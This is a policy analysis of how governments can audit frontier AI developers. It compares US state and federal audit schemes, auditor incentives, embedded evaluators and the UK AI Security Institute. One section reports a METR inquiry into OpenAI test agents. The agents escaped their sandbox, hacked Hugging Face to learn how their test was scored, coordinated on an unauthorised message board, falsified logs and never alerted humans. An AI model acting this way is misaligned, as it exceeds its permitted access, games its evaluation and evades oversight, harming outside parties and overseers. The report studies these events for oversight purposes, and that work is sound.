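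The audits begin on the same date. The auditor checks whether the company has obeyed the section of the act that requires the framework. That section also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a thorough auditor would have to compare some of the company's public claims with its records. The audit doesn't have to cover the duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, which is in a different section.

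The company largely writes the rules the auditor will judge it by. The act lists ten topics for the framework but sets no minimum level of safety. If one company promises to test each model for a month before release and another promises to test for a day, both can pass the audit by keeping their promises.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for financial audits but not yet for AI audits. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. No state official approves the choice of auditor.

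The company must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor then writes a report that describes any material deviations from the act, assesses the company's internal controls, names the audit team's members, and discloses their methods and conflicts of interest. The report must also describe the kind of information the team reviewed. An official with no technical training can tell from this whether the team tested a model or only read documents about it.

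Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management agency, which administers the act. The company makes the redactions itself, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, and must justify them as far as it safely can. The act gives officials no right to demand the full report, although it exempts any full report they hold from freedom of information requests. Illinois could fix much of this by asking the auditor, who has read everything, to state whether the redactions are reasonable, as METR did for Anthropic.

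The act does not penalize a company for a bad audit report in itself, and it gives nobody the power to block a release. The attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own framework, making false statements or skipping the audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For the smallest company required to have an audit, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. It is also roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost, so a company that cared only about the fine would have little reason to pay for a careful audit.

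The state's own staff have modest duties. They collect a yearly disclosure statement from each large developer starting in 2027, receive and review incident reports, and publish an annual report starting in 2029. Developers pay for this work through fees, so the agency could hire specialists without asking the legislature to raise taxes. But the act doesn't require any official to examine the audit reports critically or repeat any part of an audit, so an agency that did only what the act requires could fail to notice a careless report.

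### California: rules for auditors but no duty to hire one

California's governor approved two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates an official category of auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs). By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for becoming an IVO. The agency has to consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical experts and manages its conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

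The second law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, these auditors must join a public register before selling or conducting such an audit. To register, an auditor supplies contact details, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words and its standard procedures. Registration doesn't test competence, and the agency must publish a notice that it isn't endorsing anyone. Officials judge an auditor's expertise only when the auditor applies to become an IVO.

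Neither law requires a company to undergo an audit. A developer might still want one in case somebody sues it for harm, because under SB 813 an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives the company a report that must list what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the access the company gave. Officials would need that list to decide how far to trust the audit, but nobody has to send the report to the state, so they will see it only if the company shows it to them. IVOs must report to the agency and the legislature every year, but on their own methods, funding and governance.

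The agency may investigate complaints that a registered auditor has broken the rules. It can then remove the auditor from the register, after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. New York's experience suggests that few outsiders will complain about a report they have never read, and a company that received a lenient audit won't complain either. Complaints are most likely to come from the auditor's own employees, whom AB 1405 protects from retaliation.

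California's agency will need more expertise than its Illinois counterpart because it has to judge applicants' technical methods and decide when to suspend an IVO. SB 813 is meant to supply this expertise through working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This is a practical way for a government to get expertise, but it lets the companies help set the standards for their own auditors. An earlier version of the bill, analysed in the California Assembly's *SB 813*, would have created a state commission to set minimum and advanced safety standards for AI audits. Under the final law, each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether to accept them.

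Even a register costs money, and the agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The upper figure equals the annual budget of the federal centre that tests AI models.

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* also covers a third state law, Virginia's HB 797. The law directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license independent AI auditors and to recommend a bill, which legislators may consider in early 2027. The Transparency Coalition is an advocacy group that testified on the California bills and commented on the Illinois one.

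### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models with internal controls, and an internal team checks that those controls operate. An external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

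A meeting on 3 December produced the first deadlines. According to a White House statement in CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They will "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027, and are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the same date. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies settle the standards for the controls under audit. That could be useful if the auditors help to identify missing controls, but an auditor who designs a control shouldn't later judge it.

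In November, two people who work in auditing complained that the accord leaves out rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers have a commercial interest in such rules. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and a rule that favoured accredited firms would probably bring it customers.

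The complaint is still correct. California's law, AB 1405, would address part of it by barring auditors from assessing controls they designed and requiring them to disclose the limits of their work. But its register may not open until 2029, and it covers only audits of controls that state law requires. A company that hires an auditor only to satisfy the accord could fall outside it.

### The FRONTIER Act

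The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would create a more demanding scheme. Its lead sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Large frontier developers would have to undergo a yearly independent audit of their compliance, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Very large developers would also face a stricter check, in which a licensed IVO would assess them at least every six months, with timely access to unredacted materials. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, gives thresholds of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending for this group.

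The IVO would judge whether the company's framework is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk, whereas an Illinois auditor only has to establish whether the company followed its framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass in Illinois and fail under the federal bill. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports this approach because Congress wouldn't have to write detailed technical standards that might soon be out of date. But the IVOs and the officials who license them would decide what "adequate" means.

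The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce respond to an alarming result by issuing emergency orders to restrict or suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50, another legislative tracker. The same summary describes a clause that would override state laws on AI auditing, transparency and incident reporting, so the Illinois audits might never begin. In a statement, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office described a uniform federal standard as better than a patchwork of fifty state laws.

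OpenAI supports the requirement for independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and shows that it was also referred to the science committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

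### What level of assurance each scheme could reach

Most of these texts give more detail on who does the audit than on what the auditor gets to see, so audits under the same scheme could provide different levels of assurance. The table compares the weakest audit each scheme would accept with the strongest it could realistically produce.

| Scheme | Access the text promises | Weakest acceptable audit | Realistic best |
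|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | All materials reasonably necessary | A review of documents with no test of any model, which is below AAL-1 | AAL-2 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None, but the auditor must report gaps | Whatever the company agrees to | AAL-2 |
| White House Accord | None | A short review of controls that the company selects | AAL-1 at first, AAL-2 later |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Timely access to unredacted materials | Depends on the licensing rules | AAL-2 |

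Illinois comes closest to requiring AAL-2, since its audits are mainly meant to determine whether the company followed its own rules, and an AAL-2 audit can do that. The weak point is the word "materials", which an auditor could argue includes a working copy of the model with the safety filters off, while a company could argue it means documents. The attorney general could settle this early by announcing how the office interprets the act.

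None of the schemes could reach AAL-3, because none provides for continuous monitoring and all of them allow the company to pay.

### The argument for private auditors

Brundage and colleagues want an industry of commercial and nonprofit auditors, partly so that the public needn't rely on governments being expert and fast enough. A firm can match an AI laboratory's job offer in a day, while a ministry usually has to fit a specialist into a civil service pay scale. A firm can also work for clients in several states, so Illinois and Virginia don't each need to build a testing laboratory. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, hopes for a "competitive marketplace" in which verifiers would have a reason to develop better tests. Fathom has a stake in the model's success, since the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names it as the source of that bill.

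Advocates also want to disperse power. If one government office decides which models are safe, politicians can use it against a company they dislike. The Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic makes this fear reasonable. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that independent verifiers could insulate the technical facts from the political decision. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy researcher Scholl replies that the safety of vaccines has not protected them from politics.

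Politicians can ignore a private report, as Scholl says, but they would find it harder to suppress or invent a finding if several auditors had examined the same company. Private auditing therefore gives some protection against a dishonest government, though it still needs a separate safeguard against dishonest companies.

### The warning from credit ratings

Scholl's main objection is to clients choosing and paying their own auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. If an agency's analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve the top grade, AAA, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating. The agencies had government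 certification, as licensed IVOs would.

The market can favor lenient auditors even if every auditor is sincere. Suppose a strict auditor gives a quarter of its remaining clients a bad result each year, and those clients move to a lenient auditor and stay there. After five years, the strict auditor has kept about 24% of its original clients. The lenient auditor may believe in its methods, but the clients chose it because those methods rarely find problems.

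Penalties come late and may be small. Scholl cites the $745,000 fine that FTX's accountants faced after the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. An auditor charging $1 million for an AAL-2 audit would earn more than that from one client in one year. The Transparency Coalition is more hopeful, citing Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came out. Scholl accepts that Andersen's clients left, but points out that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. If only three or four firms can audit a frontier developer, regulators will also hesitate to close one.

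AI audits differ from credit ratings in two ways. Investors often relied on a rating's few letters, whereas an audit report describes what the auditor did, and a government can refuse to buy from a company whose report gives too little detail. But AI auditors face more pressure to keep their clients happy. The rating agencies rated thousands of securities, while an auditor of frontier developers has only a handful of possible clients and can't easily afford to lose one.

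### Who should choose and pay the auditor

The most direct remedy is for the state to assign the auditor. Officials can draw a name from a list without engineers, provided someone competent has approved the list. There is good evidence from pollution auditing that this can work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that randomly assigned auditors to about half of 473 factories. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and a second team measured some of the same chimneys again. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and their factories reduced their pollution.

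The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without the second measurements. It is also easier to remeasure a chimney's emissions than to recheck a company's decision to release a model. Still, the experiment is much stronger evidence than an analogy with Enron or Moody's, and it supports a package of changes that a government with few experts could copy.

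Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their tests. That is true if every firm on the list has the same chance of selection. The state could instead give more work to auditors whose findings hold up when somebody repeats their work, so that firms would compete on accuracy. This requires a reliable way to repeat the work and more than one or two qualified firms. A similar proposal for rating agencies also failed politically. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign the agencies to new securities, but Congress weakened this to a study, and the agencies' clients continued to choose them.

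Pooled fees would be easier to introduce. Illinois already divides the cost of administering its act among the large developers. If six developers needed audits costing $2 million each, the state could collect $12 million from them and pay the auditors itself. The companies would spend the same amount, but the auditors' client would be the state. Pooling does little good if the company still picks the auditor, because an auditor can then lose the work by being strict, even if the state pays.

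Alternatively, the people who rely on audits could pay for them, as investors paid for credit ratings by subscription until about 1970. That model is hard to sustain when anyone can read the results for free, and governments want AI audits to be public. A levy on the industry avoids this problem because no company can opt out.

### Job offers and liability

An auditor may also be lenient in the hope of being hired by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between auditors and AI companies. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have banned an auditor from accepting a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans this only while the person is working on the audit, so they could start negotiating for a job as soon as that work ends. The law still requires people who worked at the company on the matter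 under audit to wait 12 months before auditing it.

Qualified evaluators are scarce, and long bans could deter specialists who might later want a job at a laboratory from becoming auditors. American financial law offers a compromise. A firm may not audit a listed company if one of the company's top finance executives worked for the firm on that company's audit during the previous year, but junior staff can move more freely. California could revive its dropped 12-month rule for lead auditors only.

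Liability would make auditors pay for bad work, but only up to the value of their assets and insurance. An auditor with a combined $20 million could cover 2% of the damages from a $1 billion disaster. A $50 million disaster would also bankrupt it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger one. If the risk of bankruptcy is high, careful nonprofits may leave the market before careless firms do.

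The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have gone to the other extreme by shielding IVOs from liability, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An unconditional shield would remove one of the few penalties for being lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower protection for good-faith audits that follow established best practices. Courts will find this hard to apply until someone establishes what those practices are.

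### Who inspects the auditors

All these remedies depend on somebody noticing bad work. The United States faced this problem with financial audits after Enron, and in 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. Fees on listed companies and brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and budget. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit for AI. The government would approve its standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

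Inspections find many poor audits even in a mature profession. In 2023 the board's inspectors concluded that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors select risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, and a poor audit doesn't mean the company's accounts were false. Firms can also compromise the inspections. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, recruited staff from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. It paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the resulting case.

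A government without technical staff could supervise one expert body instead of judging every audit itself. That body would have to recruit its experts from the same small group as the auditors and the laboratories. It could be far smaller than the accounting board, which had a budget of about $400 million in 2025, because there are only a few frontier developers to audit. Several states could share one and fund it with the fees that developers already owe.

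Illinois and California could partly fill the gaps in each other's laws. Illinois will require audits from 2028 but has no procedure for deciding which auditors are competent. California will have criteria for this by the same date but can't require anyone to hire the auditors it approves. The Illinois attorney general could treat California's approval as evidence of the "demonstrated competence" that SB 315 requires, and ask any company that chose an unapproved auditor to explain why.

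## Borrowed experts: the outside inquiry at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

Illinois won't require its first audits until 2028, but an accident at an AI company may need explaining within weeks. A government without technical staff could borrow specialists for a single inquiry. The best-documented inquiry of this kind took place in the summer of 2026, when three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company invited them, and no government took part, which limited what they could ask.

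In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The models worked as agents, using software tools and choosing their own next steps. They escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's later technical report, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

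### The terms of the inquiry

OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood Research on 29 July. The team was two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, who worked under contract to METR. They describe their terms in unusual detail in their report (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

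The agreement listed seven questions about the agents' behaviour. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. It had, because some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones given those tasks. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July.

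The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a broader pattern. It also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much damage was done, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

The outside researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request data, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't run the main model involved in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either.

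METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. OpenAI therefore controlled how fast the team could work, and by the third visit it had raised the team's usage limit tenfold.

The team was free to describe the inquiry's scope and terms, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the published report, while the team's private report to the company had more than 100. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

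OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the researchers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. In a footnote, they acknowledge that they worried the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their editing. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but an official reading the report should assume that the wording is gentler than it would have been if METR had a legal right to return.

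### Finding the missing records

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. It gave the team about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and then about 200 more. It had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion. Late on the last day, it supplied the full contents of a message board that the agents had created without permission.

The researchers used the message board to check whether the transcripts were complete. On their second visit, they drew 100 random messages from the board, and 15 of them concerned the attack. They could find the sender's transcript for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

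OpenAI then searched for every agent that had used the board and provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. On the third visit, the researchers drew another 100 messages. For 93 of them, they found the exact action that had produced the message, and for six more they found a likely sender. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, it would have missed most of the evidence.

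Accountants use the same method when they pick deliveries from a warehouse log and look for each one in the sales ledger. An official with no technical training can ask any investigator whether a second record exists and how many items from it appear in the first. But OpenAI supplied both records here, so a dishonest company could have removed an agent from both. The method also depended on OpenAI being willing to hand over more data after the first check failed.

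### What the researchers found

About 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Before the report, people had believed one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The team found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. At least 96 transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified. The forgeries the team noticed were small, obvious trials, but it couldn't rule out more convincing ones.

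All these figures depend on data from OpenAI, though some are firmer than others. The number of messages comes from a fairly direct count. For the figure of 700 attackers, the transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read and classify them. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents involved. The researchers caught it making mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

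The team had only OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted and that the main model was a research model not intended for release. Hugging Face confirmed one date, reporting that it had cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

### Comparing the reports

METR, Redwood and OpenAI all published reports in late August, but METR's and Redwood's are the same document, so Redwood's version is not separate confirmation. Greenblatt (2026) also wrote a short summary for Redwood under the same title, noting that OpenAI defined the period in scope.

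OpenAI's report agrees with the researchers' on the main events and on which model was mostly responsible. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had read the researchers' drafts and used their findings. The researchers didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

OpenAI's report contains the facts that would interest a regulator most. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and an internal team noticed some of this around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty advised that the test needn't stop. In early July agents overloaded a shared system. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, four days before agents began breaking into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

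The account is credible where it embarrasses OpenAI. But the METR team had no mandate to ask who had decided to continue the tests, or whether OpenAI had left out other warnings. OpenAI also chose the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike to help validate key findings.

### A place on the assurance scale

The inquiry examined one incident, so it was not an audit of OpenAI as a whole. It provides about as much confidence as an AAL-1 audit on most questions, because it was short and accepted many of the company's statements. It came closer to AAL-2 on what the agents did in July, because the researchers read internal logs, interviewed staff and tested whether their sample was complete. They could not conclude that the company had followed its own rules, which is the main conclusion expected of an AAL-2 audit, because the agreement excluded the subject.

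Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In that report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by secretly working against people. METR agreed with the conclusion, though not with every step of the argument. METR was judging the company's own written case, whereas the researchers at OpenAI could reconstruct events from raw records. Reviewing a company's case can expose bad reasoning but is less likely to turn up facts the company left out.

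METR used a third arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report. This arrangement let METR examine the companies without waiting for an accident, but it needed their approval to publish non-public facts.

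### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company. They would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and the right to publish their findings, Krywko reports. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In later negotiations, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters story that NDTV ran as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

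Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these in public without revealing the redacted material.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines the terms reported by NDTV, ITPro (*OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), Mother Jones (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026) and Transluce (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

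| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | No customer data, legally privileged papers or model architecture |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to and may withhold information |
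| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; models, documents and staff that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire, an AI research company, at OpenAI | Faults that appear while models are training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish findings |

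Anthropic is also working with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, but NDTV describes its partnerships other than METR's as early and more limited.

OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

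In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the programme plausibly satisfies the White House Accord but not Altman's pledge. That seems right, since the accord never promised employee-level access. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer to the September pledges, at least on paper.

More access may also make evaluators less independent. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding was a recipe for "cultural capture". Chiodo worries that auditors who go to staff drinks every Friday will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Short postings would reduce this danger but might leave evaluators too little time to understand what they are examining, since the METR team needed three visits to understand one incident. Governments could instead rotate evaluators and have someone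 who has never worked at the company review their drafts.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with assessors, it dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the inquiry. He wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property. Both statements appear in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In an open letter, the three warned that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely about safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute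 over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI said on 1 October that the three had mishandled sensitive information, as Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* carries the company's longer statement of 9 October. In it, OpenAI said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but it didn't say what the breach was. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

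Outsiders can't tell which account is accurate. Both may be partly true, since a company can reasonably forbid staff to send secrets outside, and an employee can break that rule in good faith while helping an investigator. Whichever side is right, the dismissals may make future inquiries harder, because employees who don't know which answers could get them fired will probably say less. An inquiry agreement should therefore name the staff who may speak to investigators, state what they may share and protect them from punishment for sharing it.

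### How many experts there are to borrow

METR, a nonprofit that doesn't charge for assessments like the one at OpenAI, has reportedly received about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. That would pay for dozens of AAL-2 audits at the lowest price Brundage and colleagues estimate. But OpenAI raised $11 billion, more than 150 times as much, in one portion of its autumn funding round.

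Qualified evaluators are harder to find than the money to pay them. OpenAI alone employs thousands of people, far more than the few hundred full-time evaluators in Brundage and colleagues' estimate. METR now has six people at Anthropic and two assessments to run at OpenAI. After the next serious incident, the best investigators may already be working inside the company, under terms that restrict what they can tell the government. A government would be wise to sign standing contracts with several organisations beforehand, so that at least one is free of such restrictions.

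Even with more people, investigators would need AI to help read the records. The METR team's AI assistants wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis in six days, and the researchers could check only part of it. A government could pay a second group to repeat the most important counts with another company's model. This wouldn't catch every mistake, but it would reduce reliance on a model made by the company under investigation.

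### What a government gains from the report

The METR report cost governments nothing, and it corrected public understanding of the attack within six weeks. It also made it harder for OpenAI to describe the incident as the work of a few stray agents. Officials can use the report's list of excluded subjects when they question the company. They could also ask for the team's private report, which contains more of the evidence, although a request alone would not oblige OpenAI to supply it.

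A government that relies on such a report has no say over its questions, its dates or who investigates. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months. OpenAI allowed six days on site, and nobody could have compelled it to allow more.

In November California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. The METR team had agreed not to investigate whether the attack was part of such a pattern. If the lawsuit goes ahead, California can demand documents, question employees under oath and hire its own experts to interpret the answers. But that could take years, and OpenAI will contest the requests.

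American air crash investigations offer a faster model. The National Transportation Safety Board borrows engineers from the airline and the manufacturer because those engineers know the aircraft best. But the board leads the investigation, can compel companies to provide evidence, and writes its conclusions without the borrowed engineers. It also employs its own engineers. A government without technical staff could appoint an outside specialist to lead an AI inquiry and have an official with the power to demand records and testimony sign the orders.

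## Building a public testing body: the UK AI Security Institute

Britain hired its own specialists, so it does not have to find outside experts again for each inquiry. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth took charge of the effort in June 2023, the department responsible had one full-time frontier AI researcher. By 2026 the body he helped to found, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 of the most advanced models, according to the annual report of Britain's science and technology department (DSIT, 2026).

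### What the institute costs

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which carries New York Times reporting, traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told then prime minister Rishi Sunak that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. That year the government put £100 million into a taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute in November.

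The UK government's founding document for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that companies' own safety research had no common standard of quality. It also argued that only governments can test for national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. A private auditor can't easily judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work, and a government may not want an auditor to have that knowledge. The institute took its present name in February 2025 and now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

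AISI's annual budget is about eight times the $10 million that its American counterpart receives, or roughly $80 million (£60 million). The Star puts the government's backing at £360 million, which must therefore cover several years. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the institute spent this over three years, its annual budget would rise by about two-thirds. The same government budget provided £40 million for a separate unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. Britain might therefore have its own government investigators if there is another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

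Researchers' salaries account for a small part of the budget. DSIT advertised a research scientist post at £85,000, plus a pension contribution of £24,624. A hundred people on those terms would cost about £11 million a year before payroll taxes, less than a fifth of £60 million. The rest has to cover other staff, computing and research grants. A smaller government could employ ten such researchers for about £1.1 million a year, not much more than the lowest price Brundage and colleagues estimate for one AAL-2 audit.

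### Recruiting from the companies

Most of the institute's offers to technical staff fall between £65,000 and £145,000, including an allowance for technical skill. These posts are outside the pay framework for the government's other digital specialists. Even so, The Star reports that many employees gave up packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Someone who left a $2 million package for a £145,000 salary would earn about a tenth as much.

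British law normally requires the civil service to hire on merit through open competition, which can take months. The Civil Service Commission can allow exceptions, including for short-term appointments and secondments. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical talent into government, and points to the Commission's support for urgent and specialist recruitment.

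A ministry with no experts has nobody qualified to interview the first one it hires. Britain avoided this problem by appointing Hogarth, who knew the field and could attract others. The institute's leaders now include people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Technical applicants take skills tests and then have up to four interviews.

Recruiting from the industry creates conflicts of interest. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and approached $900 billion in 2026, so the sale probably cost him a great deal. Few officials are likely to make that sacrifice voluntarily, so a government should set its divestment rule before it makes a job offer.

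People also move from government to the companies. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, the chair of the House of Commons science committee objected that Matt Clifford was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. Clifford had previously advised the prime minister on AI. ARIA is separate from AISI, but both draw on the same small circle of people.

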